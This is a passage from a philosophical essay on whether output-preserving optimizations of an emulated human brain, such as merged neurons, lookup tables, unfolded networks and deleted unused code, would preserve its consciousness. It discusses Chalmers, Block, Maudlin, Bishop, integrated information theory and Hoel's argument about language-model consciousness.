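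Biology offers some reason to think the right level isn't the finest one. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who points out that living things keep working in much the same way while their parts constantly change. She compares this to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air moves through it. The patterns that matter may therefore not show up in single cells or even in small circuits. But Cao doubts that there are patterns at this middle level that some other material could reproduce.

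*Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, a forum post, goes further and gives reasons to doubt that the brain has a separate level of software at all. Computers have one because people need to load new programs onto the same machine. Brains had no such need, and the separation would have used extra energy. An upload has an obvious level of description in the variables its programmers chose to store, but they chose those variables to reproduce behaviour at a tolerable cost, so the choice is weak evidence about what experience requires.

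### Simpler neurons

Many of the savings available to a host would come from using simpler models of single cells. Some of these models can be exact. Take a neuron with two similar branches that only pass voltage along, and let *b₁* and *b₂* be the voltages of the branches, *s* the voltage of the cell body, and *i₁* and *i₂* the inputs to the branches. All voltages are relative to rest. In a toy version, the program updates them at each step by these rules:

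b₁ → 0.8b₁ + 0.1s + i₁

b₂ → 0.8b₂ + 0.1s + i₂

s → 0.7s + 0.1(b₁ + b₂)

The cell fires when *s* reaches a threshold, and *s* then returns to zero. Since the cell body responds only to the sum of the branches, the program can store that sum, *u*, and forget the separate values:

u → 0.8u + 0.2s + (i₁ + i₂)

s → 0.7s + 0.1u

The simpler cell fires at the same steps as the original for every possible series of inputs. With a hundred such branches, the program would update two numbers instead of 101.

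If each neuron counts as one component, this edit preserves the organization. The original cell could have branches at 6 and 2, or at 4 and 4, but the difference never affects what the cell does, so we can treat both cases as one state. If each branch counts as a component, the edit destroys the organization, because two interacting parts have become one. The fading argument will therefore reassure people who think experience depends on whole neurons, but not people who think it depends on branches.

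Merging branches stops working if the branches do more than pass voltage along. Suppose a branch's voltage rises by an extra 5 whenever it goes above 10. Inputs that put one branch at 12 and the other at 0 trigger this boost, but inputs that put both at 6 don't, although the sum is 12 each time. The merged cell responds the same way in both cases, so it will sometimes fire too early, too late or not at all.

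A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has one voltage for the whole cell, has the same limitation. Replacing five compartments with one gives a more than tenfold saving, but it would therefore usually prevent an exact match, even at the grain of neurons.

An engineer could instead train a small artificial network to imitate the detailed cell, including its boosts. If the network gave the same output as the cell for every series of inputs, it would be an exact replacement at the grain of neurons, whatever went on inside it. In practice, the engineer can test only some of the possible inputs, and training usually leaves a few errors. If one spike in a hundred came a millisecond late, and each of Nora's neurons fired about once a second, about a billion spikes would be late every second across her brain.

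| Edit | Same organization by compartments? | By neurons? | By groups of 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster arithmetic, identical voltages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merged branches that only pass voltage along | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trained network with exactly the cell's outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-voltage cell that fires at slightly different times | No | Only roughly | Perhaps, if the group averages survive |
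| Group averages only, no neurons | No | No | Yes, if groups affect each other only through averages |

The middle column also depends on what counts as a neuron's output. Cao notes that some of a neuron's branches produce local spikes and release signalling chemicals nearby while rarely, if ever, affecting the rest of the cell. A replacement that reproduced only the spikes leaving the cell body would miss those signals. She also counts the changes a neuron makes to itself as outputs, since they alter how it will respond later. A model that matched every spike at first but didn't learn as the real cell does would become a poor match over time.

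### Can anything but a neuron do a neuron's job?

With enough of these details, it seems doubtful that a chip could ever match a neuron. Cao argues that what a thing does limits what it can be made of. A bicycle chain made of Swiss cheese, for example, wouldn't work. A neuron's function is much more demanding than a chain's, because evolution combined the brain's information processing with its metabolism. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also serves as a signal between them. Star-shaped cells called astrocytes regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

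The forum post on computational functionalism applies the same doubt to Chalmers's chip. The chip would need detectors for every kind of neurotransmitter across its surface, a supply of chemicals for making new neurotransmitters, and a way to work out how incoming molecules move and react inside the cell, quickly enough to keep up with neighbouring neurons. It would be easier to let the real reactions take place inside the chip, but then the designer may simply have built a neuron.

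In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material. He credits Cao with starting him on this line of thought. He argues that functional similarity comes in degrees and that timing is the clearest example. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the copy works slightly differently, and if that process underlies an experience, the experience is slightly different too. Many such differences will accumulate as chips replace neurons, so he sees no reason to believe that experience stays the same. He also applies this to the switch in the dancing qualia argument, where an observer could in principle measure the difference from outside, whatever the subject notices.

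In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues that a close approximation is good enough. Brains are noisy, so a neuron's response to a given signal varies within some range, and a chip that stays within that range responds as the neuron might have. His 1993 paper also doubts that thinking could depend on the tenth decimal place of some quantity in the brain, because background noise would drown it out.

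Godfrey-Smith replies that a neuron's own activity also changes it, that it never responds twice in quite the same way, and that these effects build up over time, so comparing single responses misses them. He is right that a copy would drift from what the original would have done. But so would Dave's own brain if its noise had been slightly different this morning, and nobody would worry that this affected his consciousness. The drift becomes a problem if the copy also changes by different rules, as a chip that matched only today's responses probably would.

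Godfrey-Smith thinks the details most likely to matter are those that a description in terms of spikes leaves out. Besides sending signals from cell to cell, nervous systems produce large, slow patterns of electrical activity, which come partly from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire. He describes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues showed fruit flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. At first, the flies' brain activity mostly matched the flicker of the large object, which flies usually prefer. Then the researchers switched on a reward circuit in connection with the small object. The flies became more likely to attend to it, and its flicker became synchronized with a faster rhythm that their brains produced on their own.

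This connects the rhythms with attention but does not show that experience depends on them. Ned Block asked Godfrey-Smith why, if these rhythms matter so much, the constant flicker of electric lights has no obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls it a good question and offers no answer.

Chalmers can accommodate much of this. He says that if other brain cells play a real part in how the brain works, they are components too, and the surgeons must replace them along with the neurons. He could treat electrical rhythms the same way, including them in the functional description if they affect what neurons do. If they affect nothing, he would say they make no difference to experience either, which is what his argument is meant to show.

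Chalmers mainly replies that the principle is conditional and doesn't require that anyone can build an isomorph. Cao agrees that her doubts are compatible with the principle. Chalmers adds that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary to accept the principle for those pairs and reject it for the rest. His main reply defends the principle but makes it less useful, because if only neurons can match neurons, the principle implies only that two matching brains have matching experiences, which hardly anyone doubted.

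None of this shows that consciousness requires neurons. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, accept that humanlike consciousness might be hard to separate from human biology, but argue that other physical materials can support conscious experience. They disagree with each other about whether computer chips can. Brunet argues that some existing machines meet Godfrey-Smith's own criteria, which concern the scale, context and randomness of the activity in living things.

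### An upload that was never an exact copy

Cao and Godfrey-Smith would call Nora a rough approximation of a brain. Her emulation includes neurons' voltages but no astrocytes, ATP or drifting molecules. If those details belong to the brain's functional organization, Nora isn't an isomorph of the woman whose brain the engineers scanned, and Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that Nora is conscious. On Godfrey-Smith's view she probably isn't, because an ordinary computer would only model the brain's large electrical patterns and wouldn't contain them. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) similarly distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which also has the same relevant measurable properties and runs on the same relevant causal processes. If only a duplicate can have experiences, Nora never had any, so pruning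 her can't remove them.

If Nora is conscious anyway, as Wei Dai's scenario assumes, the doubts about matching neurons are much weaker for exact edits, because two versions of a program can match perfectly in their stored variables. Godfrey-Smith asks defenders of neural replacement whether they really mean no differences at all, not even of a millisecond. An engineer can answer yes for Nora's voltages and check that they are identical in both versions.

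However, the engineer would be measuring time in program steps, and faster code finishes each step sooner in real time. Godfrey-Smith complains that functionalists have tended to ignore time, as if a mind were like Microsoft Word, which is the same program on a slow computer as on a fast one. If the real duration of a process matters to experience, even the safest efficiency edit changes something relevant. But running Nora on a faster processor would change it too, without any edit to her program.

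Anyone who grants that Nora is conscious has already accepted some simplification, since the engineers left molecules out of her program. But her consciousness would show only that the details already left out were unnecessary. It would not give a host reason to simplify further, first to cells with one voltage and then to group averages. Her program still includes all the neurons, so her consciousness would be no evidence about whether they are necessary.

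## Edits that keep every output but change the inner workings

Faster arithmetic and merged branches leave all of Nora's neurons in place. To reduce computation much further, an optimizer would have to stop modelling neurons. It might work out what signals her whole visual system sends to the rest of her program for any series of inputs, then replace that system with something that sends the same signals using less computation. Such a replacement is locally equivalent to the original, meaning that it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever its inner workings.

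Chalmers allows such edits to a single neuron, since the chip that replaces it in his story needs only the right inputs and outputs. He doesn't repeat the argument with larger and larger parts, and he might not accept that extension, but it is the obvious way to find out how much pruning the argument can cover.

### From the visual system to the whole mind

Suppose the optimizer replaces Nora's visual system piece by piece while she looks at a red apple, until one trained network does all of that system's work. The circuits she uses to hear, to plan her afternoon and to judge what she is seeing are unchanged and receive the same numbers at the same steps as before, so she still judges that the apple looks bright red. She is also still conscious, since she can hear and her tooth hurts. If the new network had removed the colour from her experience, she would be as badly wrong about her experience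 as Joe is about his, and anyone who finds Joe's case implausible should find hers implausible too.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, imagine similar surgery on hearing. An implant with completely different wiring replaces the brain's sound-processing areas, but receives and sends the same trains of spikes. The rest of the brain works as before, and the patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. Doerig and colleagues admit that the brain's sound system may not be separate enough to be replaced in this way. The same doubt applies to Nora, because if van Heuveln and colleagues are right that people remember colours with some of the machinery they use to see them, replacing her visual system also replaces part of her memory.

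The argument runs into difficulty when the optimizer reaches the circuits for judgment and memory. Suppose it replaces everything between the signals from Nora's virtual tooth and the words "it's agony". The new part receives the same signals and produces the same words, but the process Nora used to judge her pain is gone. The new part may contain a belief that the tooth hurts, or it may have no such belief, like Chalmers's perfect actor.

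If her pain and her belief about it disappeared together, nobody would be mistaken. Chalmers's premise therefore doesn't rule out a program that still reports a toothache while the mind it runs has no pain and no belief about pain. The loss could also be gradual. Each of a hundred edits could remove one per cent of the pain's original intensity and lower her estimate of it by the same amount. At every stage she would be almost exactly right about how much her tooth hurt, while the program's output still described agony. An optimizer wouldn't be designed to produce this result, but if it checked only her words, nothing in that check would prevent it.

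Chalmers told Searle that nothing in an isomorph's brain could hold true beliefs that contradict what the isomorph says. He can't make this argument about Nora once the optimizer has rebuilt the parts that form her beliefs.

Some philosophers would deny that her belief could disappear, because they think believing one has toothache is just being disposed to complain, avoid cold drinks and look for a dentist. On that view, an edit that preserves all her behaviour also preserves the belief, so a faded Nora would be mistaken after all, and the argument would work for parts of any size. One reply to Slepnev's warning about uploads claims that a modified version of Chalmers's thought experiments could show that anything that acts like us has our qualia. The modification isn't spelled out, but it would need an account of belief like this one.

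### A machine with an answer for everything

If the replaced parts can be any size, a single part can replace the whole mind. In 1999, a mailing-list contributor who signed as Hal described a way to do this in *RE: Implementation*, using an idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Programmers sometimes speed up a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same simple rule, by storing what small patches of the grid will turn into. The program can then look up the result and skip the steps in between. Nobody would worry that doing this for a small patch removes consciousness. But the patches can grow until one covers the grid and the whole computation has become a lookup table. Hal points out that if the original computation was conscious and the table isn't, we have to explain where consciousness went, and whether it went gradually or suddenly.

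Philosophers had already considered a lookup table for a whole mind. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party always talks sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it picks again from the conversations that match everything so far. The programmers might give it a personality by writing whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could converse sensibly for an hour, because the programmers thought of anything clever it says, such as a pun.

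Block's argument isn't limited to typed conversation. He argues that one could round off the signals from a person's senses finely enough to make no difference to what the person does, and that only finitely many sequences of rounded signals could then occur in a given time. The programmers could list a response to each sequence, and a robot with that list would act as a person would in every situation.

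Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks the corresponding question about consciousness. He imagines a giant lookup table that stores a human brain's response to every possible series of sensations, and wonders why it would write philosophy papers about its inner life. He thinks the likeliest explanation is that somebody filled in the table by running a model of the brain on all those sensations. This would have created unimaginable numbers of people, some in extreme pain and most driven mad by meaningless input. The table would talk about consciousness because they did, much as a phone does because somebody is speaking at the other end. Yudkowsky thinks that neither this table nor one with the same entries that came about by chance would be conscious.

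Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay, however, were happy to call the table conscious, and so was Moravec. According to Hal's *Re: Implementation* (1999), posted a week before the message about growing patches, Moravec thinks the table holds enough information to reconstruct the program that generated it. If each can be recovered from the other, they may be the same mind in different forms. Hal doubts that the recovery would always work, because the table records the program's outputs but not its moods or the answers it considered and rejected, and some people never reveal their secrets.

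Another defence of the lookup table comes close to a defence of pruning. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody has to write the entries by hand. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, standard program transformations could turn it into the table automatically. McDermott concludes that the table, as an "optimized" version of the model, should get credit for whatever mental states we grant the model. But these transformations guarantee only that the outputs stay the same, and the dispute is about whether mental states survive them. McDermott also claims only that the table might be intelligent, and his argument depends on having a model that explains the mind, leaving aside its experiences.

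He makes a fair point that people who find the table absurd tend to picture the trivial program that reads it, when they should consider the table as a whole. Chalmers makes a similar point about the homunculus who updates a hundred billion records. But those records change one another, while the table's entries do nothing until the program reads one.

The table can't be dismissed as a recording, though. *Re: Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, a mailing-list post from 2001, quotes the observation that a recording follows one fixed course, whereas a huge lookup table has an entry for every input it might have received.

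Someone who wants to apply the fading argument to parts of every size could therefore follow Moravec and accept that the table is conscious, or decide that an argument with this result can't be trusted, even for neurons and chips. The second choice seems too hasty. The original argument had a separate reason to think that Joe judges as Dave does, which is that every part of his brain goes through the same states as Dave's, and nothing comparable is true of the table.

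The remaining choice is to stop applying the argument where the edits reach the processes that judge and remember. The reason for this limit is that the argument needs a mind that is wrong about itself, and there may not be one beyond this point. If the optimizer crosses the limit, Nora might keep all her experience or lose some, and we couldn't use Chalmers's reasoning to determine which. The limit is also hard to locate, because judgment doesn't happen in one part of the brain.

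### Would size give the machine away?

Nobody will ever build a lookup table for a whole mind, because it would need too many entries. Suppose Nora receives only ten bits of information at each step of her program, so that there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible inputs at the first step. At ten thousand steps a second, she completes 100 steps in a hundredth of a second. By then there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible input histories, and the table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

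A table of conversations would be no easier to store. Yudkowsky calculates that covering exchanges of twenty ten-word remarks would take 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries, even with a vocabulary of only 850 words. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's typing. He replies that the size doesn't matter because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which a single logically possible counterexample can refute. He adds, less persuasively, that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head.

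The reply serves Block's purpose, but a hosting company's customers care about what could actually be on the server. If a program of ordinary size can keep up Nora's side of any conversation, it must be working out the answers rather than looking them up, so her behaviour is evidence of a good deal of inner structure. McDermott reports a proposal by Dowe and Hajek to add a size limit to the Turing test, so that a program has to compress its information about the world.

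Compressing an emulated brain may often preserve its structure. If Nora can say what she would see from any spot in her childhood kitchen, a model of the kitchen takes far less memory than a list of her answers. To compare today's toothache with last winter's, she also needs some internal state that varies with the strength of each pain. An optimizer that saves memory would therefore tend to keep both the model and this state, and perhaps whatever makes them conscious as well.

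But that last step is only a hope. Block discusses an amended definition that counts a system as intelligent if it responds sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. He answers that accepting the amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also describes a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It could run for a decade on the same equipment it needs for an hour, but he doubts that it would be intelligent. His doubtful cases also include a machine that simulates a person's neurons, which is what Nora was before anyone edited her. Someone who assumes that uploads are conscious therefore can't accept all of his examples.

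Slepnev imagines a sealed box that says "I'm conscious" and "I experience red" at all the right moments. A trustworthy source has told us that the box is an optimized upload of the kind Dai described, but Slepnev isn't sure that it has experiences. When somebody objected that the most compact program would probably keep the machinery behind "I see red", he replied that people can say very little about consciousness. A program might therefore need only a few stock responses on the subject, like the chatbot ELIZA, even if it needed a lot of machinery for everything else.

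This seems right about direct questions. When asked what red is like, most people say it is warm or bright and then can't say much more. But people also reveal their experience indirectly, when they match paints or wince before the dentist touches the tooth. Nora's program has to keep every distinction that affects these reactions. Her reactions can't settle whether the program could keep those distinctions without the experience, which remains an open question.

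Slepnev supports his doubt by arguing from analogy that minds with different contents can behave identically. He imagines a world where the Moon landings were a hoax, and a man at a computer terminal who knows this and is absolutely determined never to reveal it. Nobody could tell from his messages that he knows. Similarly, nobody could tell whether a woman who is good at four-dimensional geometry is lying when she says she can picture four-dimensional objects.

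The man's secret would be an obvious thing for an optimizer to remove. If no input would ever make him reveal it, a program without that knowledge can match his outputs exactly, including the pause when somebody mentions Apollo 11. Pain is harder to remove because it has so many effects. An optimizer that deleted Nora's toothache would have to replace it with something else that makes her wince, complain and sleep badly. The analogy shows that behaviour doesn't determine every fact about a mind. But both people in each of Slepnev's examples are conscious, so the analogy gives no direct reason to think that consciousness is one of the undetermined facts.

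### Removing the loops

Some scientific theories do give a reason. A neural network is recurrent if signals can travel round it and affect the units they came from, and feedforward if they only move on to the next layer. A single recurrent unit can track whether a light has flashed an odd number of times by combining its own last value with each new input. Engineers could get the same answers without a loop by building a row of a hundred units, one for each of a hundred inputs. Each unit would combine its own input with the value of the unit before it, so no unit would affect itself.

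Turning a recurrent network into a feedforward one like this is called unfolding. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that any network in a certain broad class, with *n* units and running for *T* steps, has a feedforward equivalent with *n*(*T* + 1) units. By that formula, a second of Nora's life would take about 10¹⁵ units, ten thousand times her number of neurons.

Under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, the unfolded network isn't conscious. On this theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a single whole, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). A feedforward network has a Φ of zero because its input comes from outside and its output never feeds back into it. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, accept that a feedforward system behaving exactly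 like a human being would be a "perfect" zombie, though not a physical duplicate of one.

Doerig and colleagues use the same fact against the theory. Their argument has four premises. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements such as people's reports. Any recurrent system has a feedforward counterpart with the same inputs and outputs. No experiment can tell the two apart without looking inside. Researchers can't start by treating some kind of brain activity as the mark of consciousness, because its basis in the brain is what they are trying to find. If the feedforward system is conscious, a theory that requires loops is false. Defenders of the theory can say that the system isn't conscious, but Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could show they are right. The argument also applies to Lamme's theory, on which visual experience requires recurrent activity.

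Doerig and colleagues also show how to insert a device with a high Φ into a feedforward network and then cancel its effect on the output. With the right device, the system could report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it is experiencing the smell of ham.

Defenders of the theory reply that they start from experience itself and build the theory from its features, according to a blog post about their published answer, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020). They also think it fair to consider what we know about the inside of a human head when comparing a person with a black box. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that this undermines the theory's own starting points, which rely on reports of experience. If experience can vary without affecting what people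 say about it, nobody should trust those reports.

That answer resembles Chalmers's complaint about Joe, and Block would presumably resist it in the same way. The reports could be accurate in every brain that has ever existed but wrong in an unfolded one. Doerig and colleagues may be right that no outside test could confirm this, but it could still be true, so their argument gives the owner of an unfolded upload little reassurance.

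Global workspace theory, which emphasizes broadcasting, has a different implication. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next, and other processes can read them from any layer. They think this still counts as broadcasting, so an unfolded workspace would be as conscious as the original. They say the same about theories based on higher-order thought or on prediction. But the unfolding argument would also apply to a workspace theory that required the loops themselves.

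*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) proposes that any measure of consciousness should give two systems the same score if their overall states lead to one another in the same pattern. This rule requires more than matching outputs, but it ignores how each state divides into parts. Chalmers stopped describing minds as single automata because such descriptions also leave out that division.

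Unfolding Nora step by step might be among the milder edits. Her program would write each new set of voltages into fresh memory instead of over the old set. This removes the loops, since no stored number ever affects itself, but her judging circuits still go through the same voltages in the same order. Someone who accepts the fading argument for faster arithmetic should probably accept it here too, if they treat a neuron's successive copies as one component. A feedforward network trained only to reproduce her outputs is a bigger change, because it need not contain anything that corresponds to her neurons.

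Under integrated information theory, none of these edits would affect Nora's consciousness, because she never had any. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, notes that on this theory even a simulated brain on a computer isn't conscious. Unfolding would matter to an upload whose hardware was itself wired like a brain. The upload's host would seldom want to unfold it, since feedforward versions usually need many more units. But Doerig and colleagues mention image recognition as an exception, so the visual system might be the first to lose its loops.

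### Can any theory be tested against a pruned mind?

Hoel thinks workspace theories are in as much trouble as theories about loops. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel 2026, first released in December 2025) develops a framework from *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel 2020). Researchers test a theory of consciousness by using it to predict what someone is experiencing from what is happening inside them, and comparing that prediction with what they infer from the person's reports and other behaviour. A mismatch counts against the theory.

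If a system with the same outputs but different workings replaces the person, the inference drawn from those outputs stays the same. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference, and Hoel regards the theory as refuted before anyone runs an experiment. If the prediction can never change because it depends only on behaviour, it can't conflict with the reports, so no experiment could refute the theory. Hoel calls such a theory trivial.

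One of Hoel's substitutes is the shortest program with the same outputs as the original. Such a program must exist, even if nobody can find it. Wei Dai's optimizer would produce it if length were the only thing being minimized. A hosting company might not want the result, because it could be extremely slow. Suppose a workspace theorist says that Nora is conscious and the shortest program isn't. By Hoel's standard, the theory fails, because both programs report the same toothache. If the theorist says that both must be conscious because they behave alike, the theory is trivial.

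This seems to make the mistake of treating the shortest program's reports as seriously as Nora's. If we know an optimizer kept a program because it says "my tooth hurts" at the right times, its saying so is weak evidence that anything hurts. We had better reasons to trust Nora's reports before the pruning, when nobody had selected her program for its words alone. So a theory that treats the two differently doesn't contradict equally strong evidence in both cases. Hoel's framework does show that a behavioural test could contribute little, since the test would give the same result before and after every exact edit.

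His main target is large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and he considers those whose internal settings stay fixed during use. A feedforward network with a single hidden layer can approximate such a model's outputs as closely as one likes, and a lookup table can reproduce that network's outputs. He argues that only a trivial theory could imply that the table is conscious. Any theory that implied the model was conscious would have to rely on a difference between the model and the table that doesn't show in their outputs, so it would fail the substitution test. Assuming that some testable and informative theory of consciousness is true, he concludes that the models aren't conscious.

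In June 2026 Julian D'Costa objected that the lookup table has no outputs for anyone to observe. D'Costa's paper, *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, uses the example of Pythia 12b, a small model that reads up to 2,048 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,688. The model fits in about 40 gigabytes, but a table of its responses would need 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, and data centres on every planet in the galaxy could store only a tiny fraction of it. Researchers infer experience from what a physical system does, so D'Costa argues that they have no inference about the table to compare with a theory's prediction. Anyone who does see such behaviour can conclude that something more structured than a table is producing it.

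Hoel replied that a theory can fail because of a machine too big to build. If physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, its size wouldn't save the theory. He added that the table is only one of his substitutes. The shortest program is harder for D'Costa to dismiss, since it can't be longer than the model it replaces. But D'Costa's remark about evidence still holds. A customer who talks to a pruned upload can be certain of little about how it works, except that it isn't a table.

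Hoel believes that human beings escape his argument because they keep learning. A fixed table always gives the same answer to the same input, so it can't replace someone who changes with each conversation. The table could look up the entire history of inputs along with the latest one, but Hoel says this changes what counts as the input, so the substitution isn't fair. This objection looks weak for uploads. Nora's input-output behaviour always included how she would respond to whole sequences of inputs, and a machine could store its past inputs internally without anyone who talked to it seeing a difference.

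An exact edit can't stop Nora from behaving as if she learned, but it might replace the changes in her connections with such a record. If consciousness requires continual learning, as Hoel proposes, that would be a serious loss. His proposal would be less help in comparing two programs that both really learn but differ in everything else, because he doesn't claim that continual learning is enough for consciousness.

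## Deleting unused and duplicate parts

A copy of Nora that exists only for a week of bookkeeping can lose her memory of a seaside holiday without any change in her outputs. If the code for recalling the holiday is stored but never runs, deleting it doesn't change the calculations that produce those outputs either. The deletion changes only her counterfactual structure, meaning what she would have done on inputs she never receives.

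People often forget holidays, so deleting one memory of a holiday seems harmless. But a host who knew every input Nora would receive that week could delete every part those inputs wouldn't use, leaving a program that could produce only that week. Whether that program would still have a toothache depends on whether experience requires only what happens in a system, or also what would have happened with different inputs.

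### A machine made mostly of idle parts

To separate these two possibilities, Maudlin (1989) asks in *Computation and Consciousness*, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" He begins with a machine called Klara, which runs a program that we can suppose produces a toothache. Klara could be made of anything, but he pictures clockwork. It stores data in a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Its next move depends on its internal state and whether the trough in front of it is full.

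With a given starting arrangement of water, Klara visits the troughs in a fixed order. Say it goes to number 18, then 20, then 19, then back to 18. Maudlin moves the troughs into a row in that order and uses a pipe to join two troughs that both serve as number 18, so that they fill and empty together. Klara now travels straight along the row, so a much simpler device could replace it. An arm with a hose could slide from left to right, filling some troughs and knocking out the plugs of others, and make the same changes as Klara in the same order. But the arm isn't computing anything, because it would do the same whatever the troughs contained.

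Maudlin then adds parts that let the machine handle other starting arrangements. He puts a float in each trough and runs a chain from each float to a separate copy of Klara. A block of wood jams that copy's gears in the state Klara would be in at that step. If a trough contains the wrong amount of water, its float moves when the arm arrives, the chain pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It does what Klara would do with any starting arrangement, so it runs Klara's program. A toothache lasting 10,000 steps would require about 10,000 copies of Klara.

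With the original arrangement of water, however, no float moves and every copy stays frozen. All that happens is that the arm slides along the row, releasing the latch on each float as it passes. Maudlin argues that three claims are therefore inconsistent:

1. Anything that runs the right program on the right data has the experience.
2. Nothing has an experience unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
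3. Two systems that do exactly the same physical things over a period have the same experiences during it.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm on its own does not. But Olympia and the arm do the same things, so the third claim implies that they feel the same.

Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer a possible objection, that the frozen copies make the physical process different. If we remove some pins that the ball never goes near, the machine would respond differently to other launches, but a ball launched the same way as before would make exactly the same trip.

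He also describes changes far smaller than removing 10,000 clockwork machines. In one, a thin piece of metal hangs between the gear teeth of each frozen copy without touching them. The gears would now jam if a chain ever pulled out a block, so Olympia no longer runs the program and should lose its toothache. In another, the chains rust, and the toothache should end at the moment they become too weak to move the blocks, although every part moves just as it did before.

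Suppose recordings show that the neurons in a woman's brain fired in the same pattern on two occasions. Researchers would conclude that she had the same experience twice. But if a connection between neurons that were inactive both times had broken in the meantime, then on the computational view she might have been conscious only the first time. Maudlin thinks this contradicts everything we know about the brain.

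He objects only to the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness, not to functionalism as a whole. He allows that a silicon brain or a brain of water pipes might be conscious. A functionalist who cares about the causes that actually produce a system's behaviour can say that the frozen copies make no difference. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replies instead that Olympia isn't computing, because the data don't actively cause its activity. This reply is attractive because the arm never responds to the water. But the arm keeps going only because no float has moved, so one could argue that the water has some influence on it.

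### Deleting branches from a robot that sees red

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, attacks the computational view by deleting parts, using Chalmers's own method. He starts with a simple machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel has three positions and clicks to the next one every second unless somebody applies a brake. A lamp lights when the wheel reaches position 3. The machine follows six rules, which give its next position:

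| | From position 1 | From position 2 | From position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake off | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Brake on | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If nobody touches the brake, the wheel goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and uses only the top row. We could delete the rules in the bottom row one by one without affecting that run. Once they are gone, even a car's mileage counter can match the wheel if we label its first and fourth readings "1", its second and fifth "2", and its third and sixth "3". Putnam's argument about rocks relied on labels like these, and Chalmers answered that such objects don't follow the right rules for other inputs. Bishop asks how rules that a machine never uses could matter to what it experiences.

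Bishop imagines a robot, R1, whose program has the same detailed organization as a conscious being. Its camera points at a red square throughout, and it keeps reporting that the square is red. A second robot, R2, goes through the same series of computational states, but each state leads to a fixed successor whatever the camera picks up. To turn R1 into R2, Bishop finds a point where R1's program could have gone either way and deletes the branch it didn't take. He repeats this until no alternatives are left. Suppose that takes a thousand deletions. While facing the red square, the robots with 399 and 400 deletions do exactly the same thing and differ only in code that neither uses.

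If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must change somewhere along the series. Bishop finds it implausible that removing unused code could change it, so he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. He also thinks that, with suitable labels, almost any physical object goes through R2's sequence of states. Functionalism would then imply that experience is everywhere, so he rejects functionalism.

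Bishop turns the fading argument against Chalmers by using a series of small changes to argue that a machine without the original organization must share the experience too. He can also borrow Chalmers's reply to Searle. Everything active in R1 is still active in the robot with 400 deletions, so nothing in that robot could amount to the loss of a thought.

In the unpublished paper *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah (2009) quotes Chalmers's reply that the deletions gradually produce a "wind-up" system and plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs along the way. If belief and experience disappear together, no robot in the series is badly wrong about its own experience, and the fading argument doesn't apply. This fits Chalmers's functional account of judgment. Believing that a square is red involves being ready to say something else if it turns green, but R2 would say "red" whatever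 it was shown.

Bishop anticipates part of this with a case in which a fault leaves R1's image memory permanently holding a picture of a red square. R1 will now say "red" in front of anything, but its program is unchanged and reads the same data as before, so its experience should be unchanged too, as in a hallucination. Chalmers answers that this robot resembles a blind person. It no longer sees the scene, but its thinking could still go differently if its other thoughts were different. He contrasts it with a humanoid set up in advance to go through one series of brain states, and finds it most plausible that the blind person is conscious and the humanoid isn't.

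He seems right about the camera, but that doesn't explain why unused responses should matter to a toothache. Chalmers grants that this may be hard to see at first, but says it is hard to see how *any* physical property could affect consciousness. That is true. Still, as Maudlin points out, stimulating a particular area of the brain can cause pain at that moment, so we know that activity matters. Nobody has comparable evidence about parts that do nothing.

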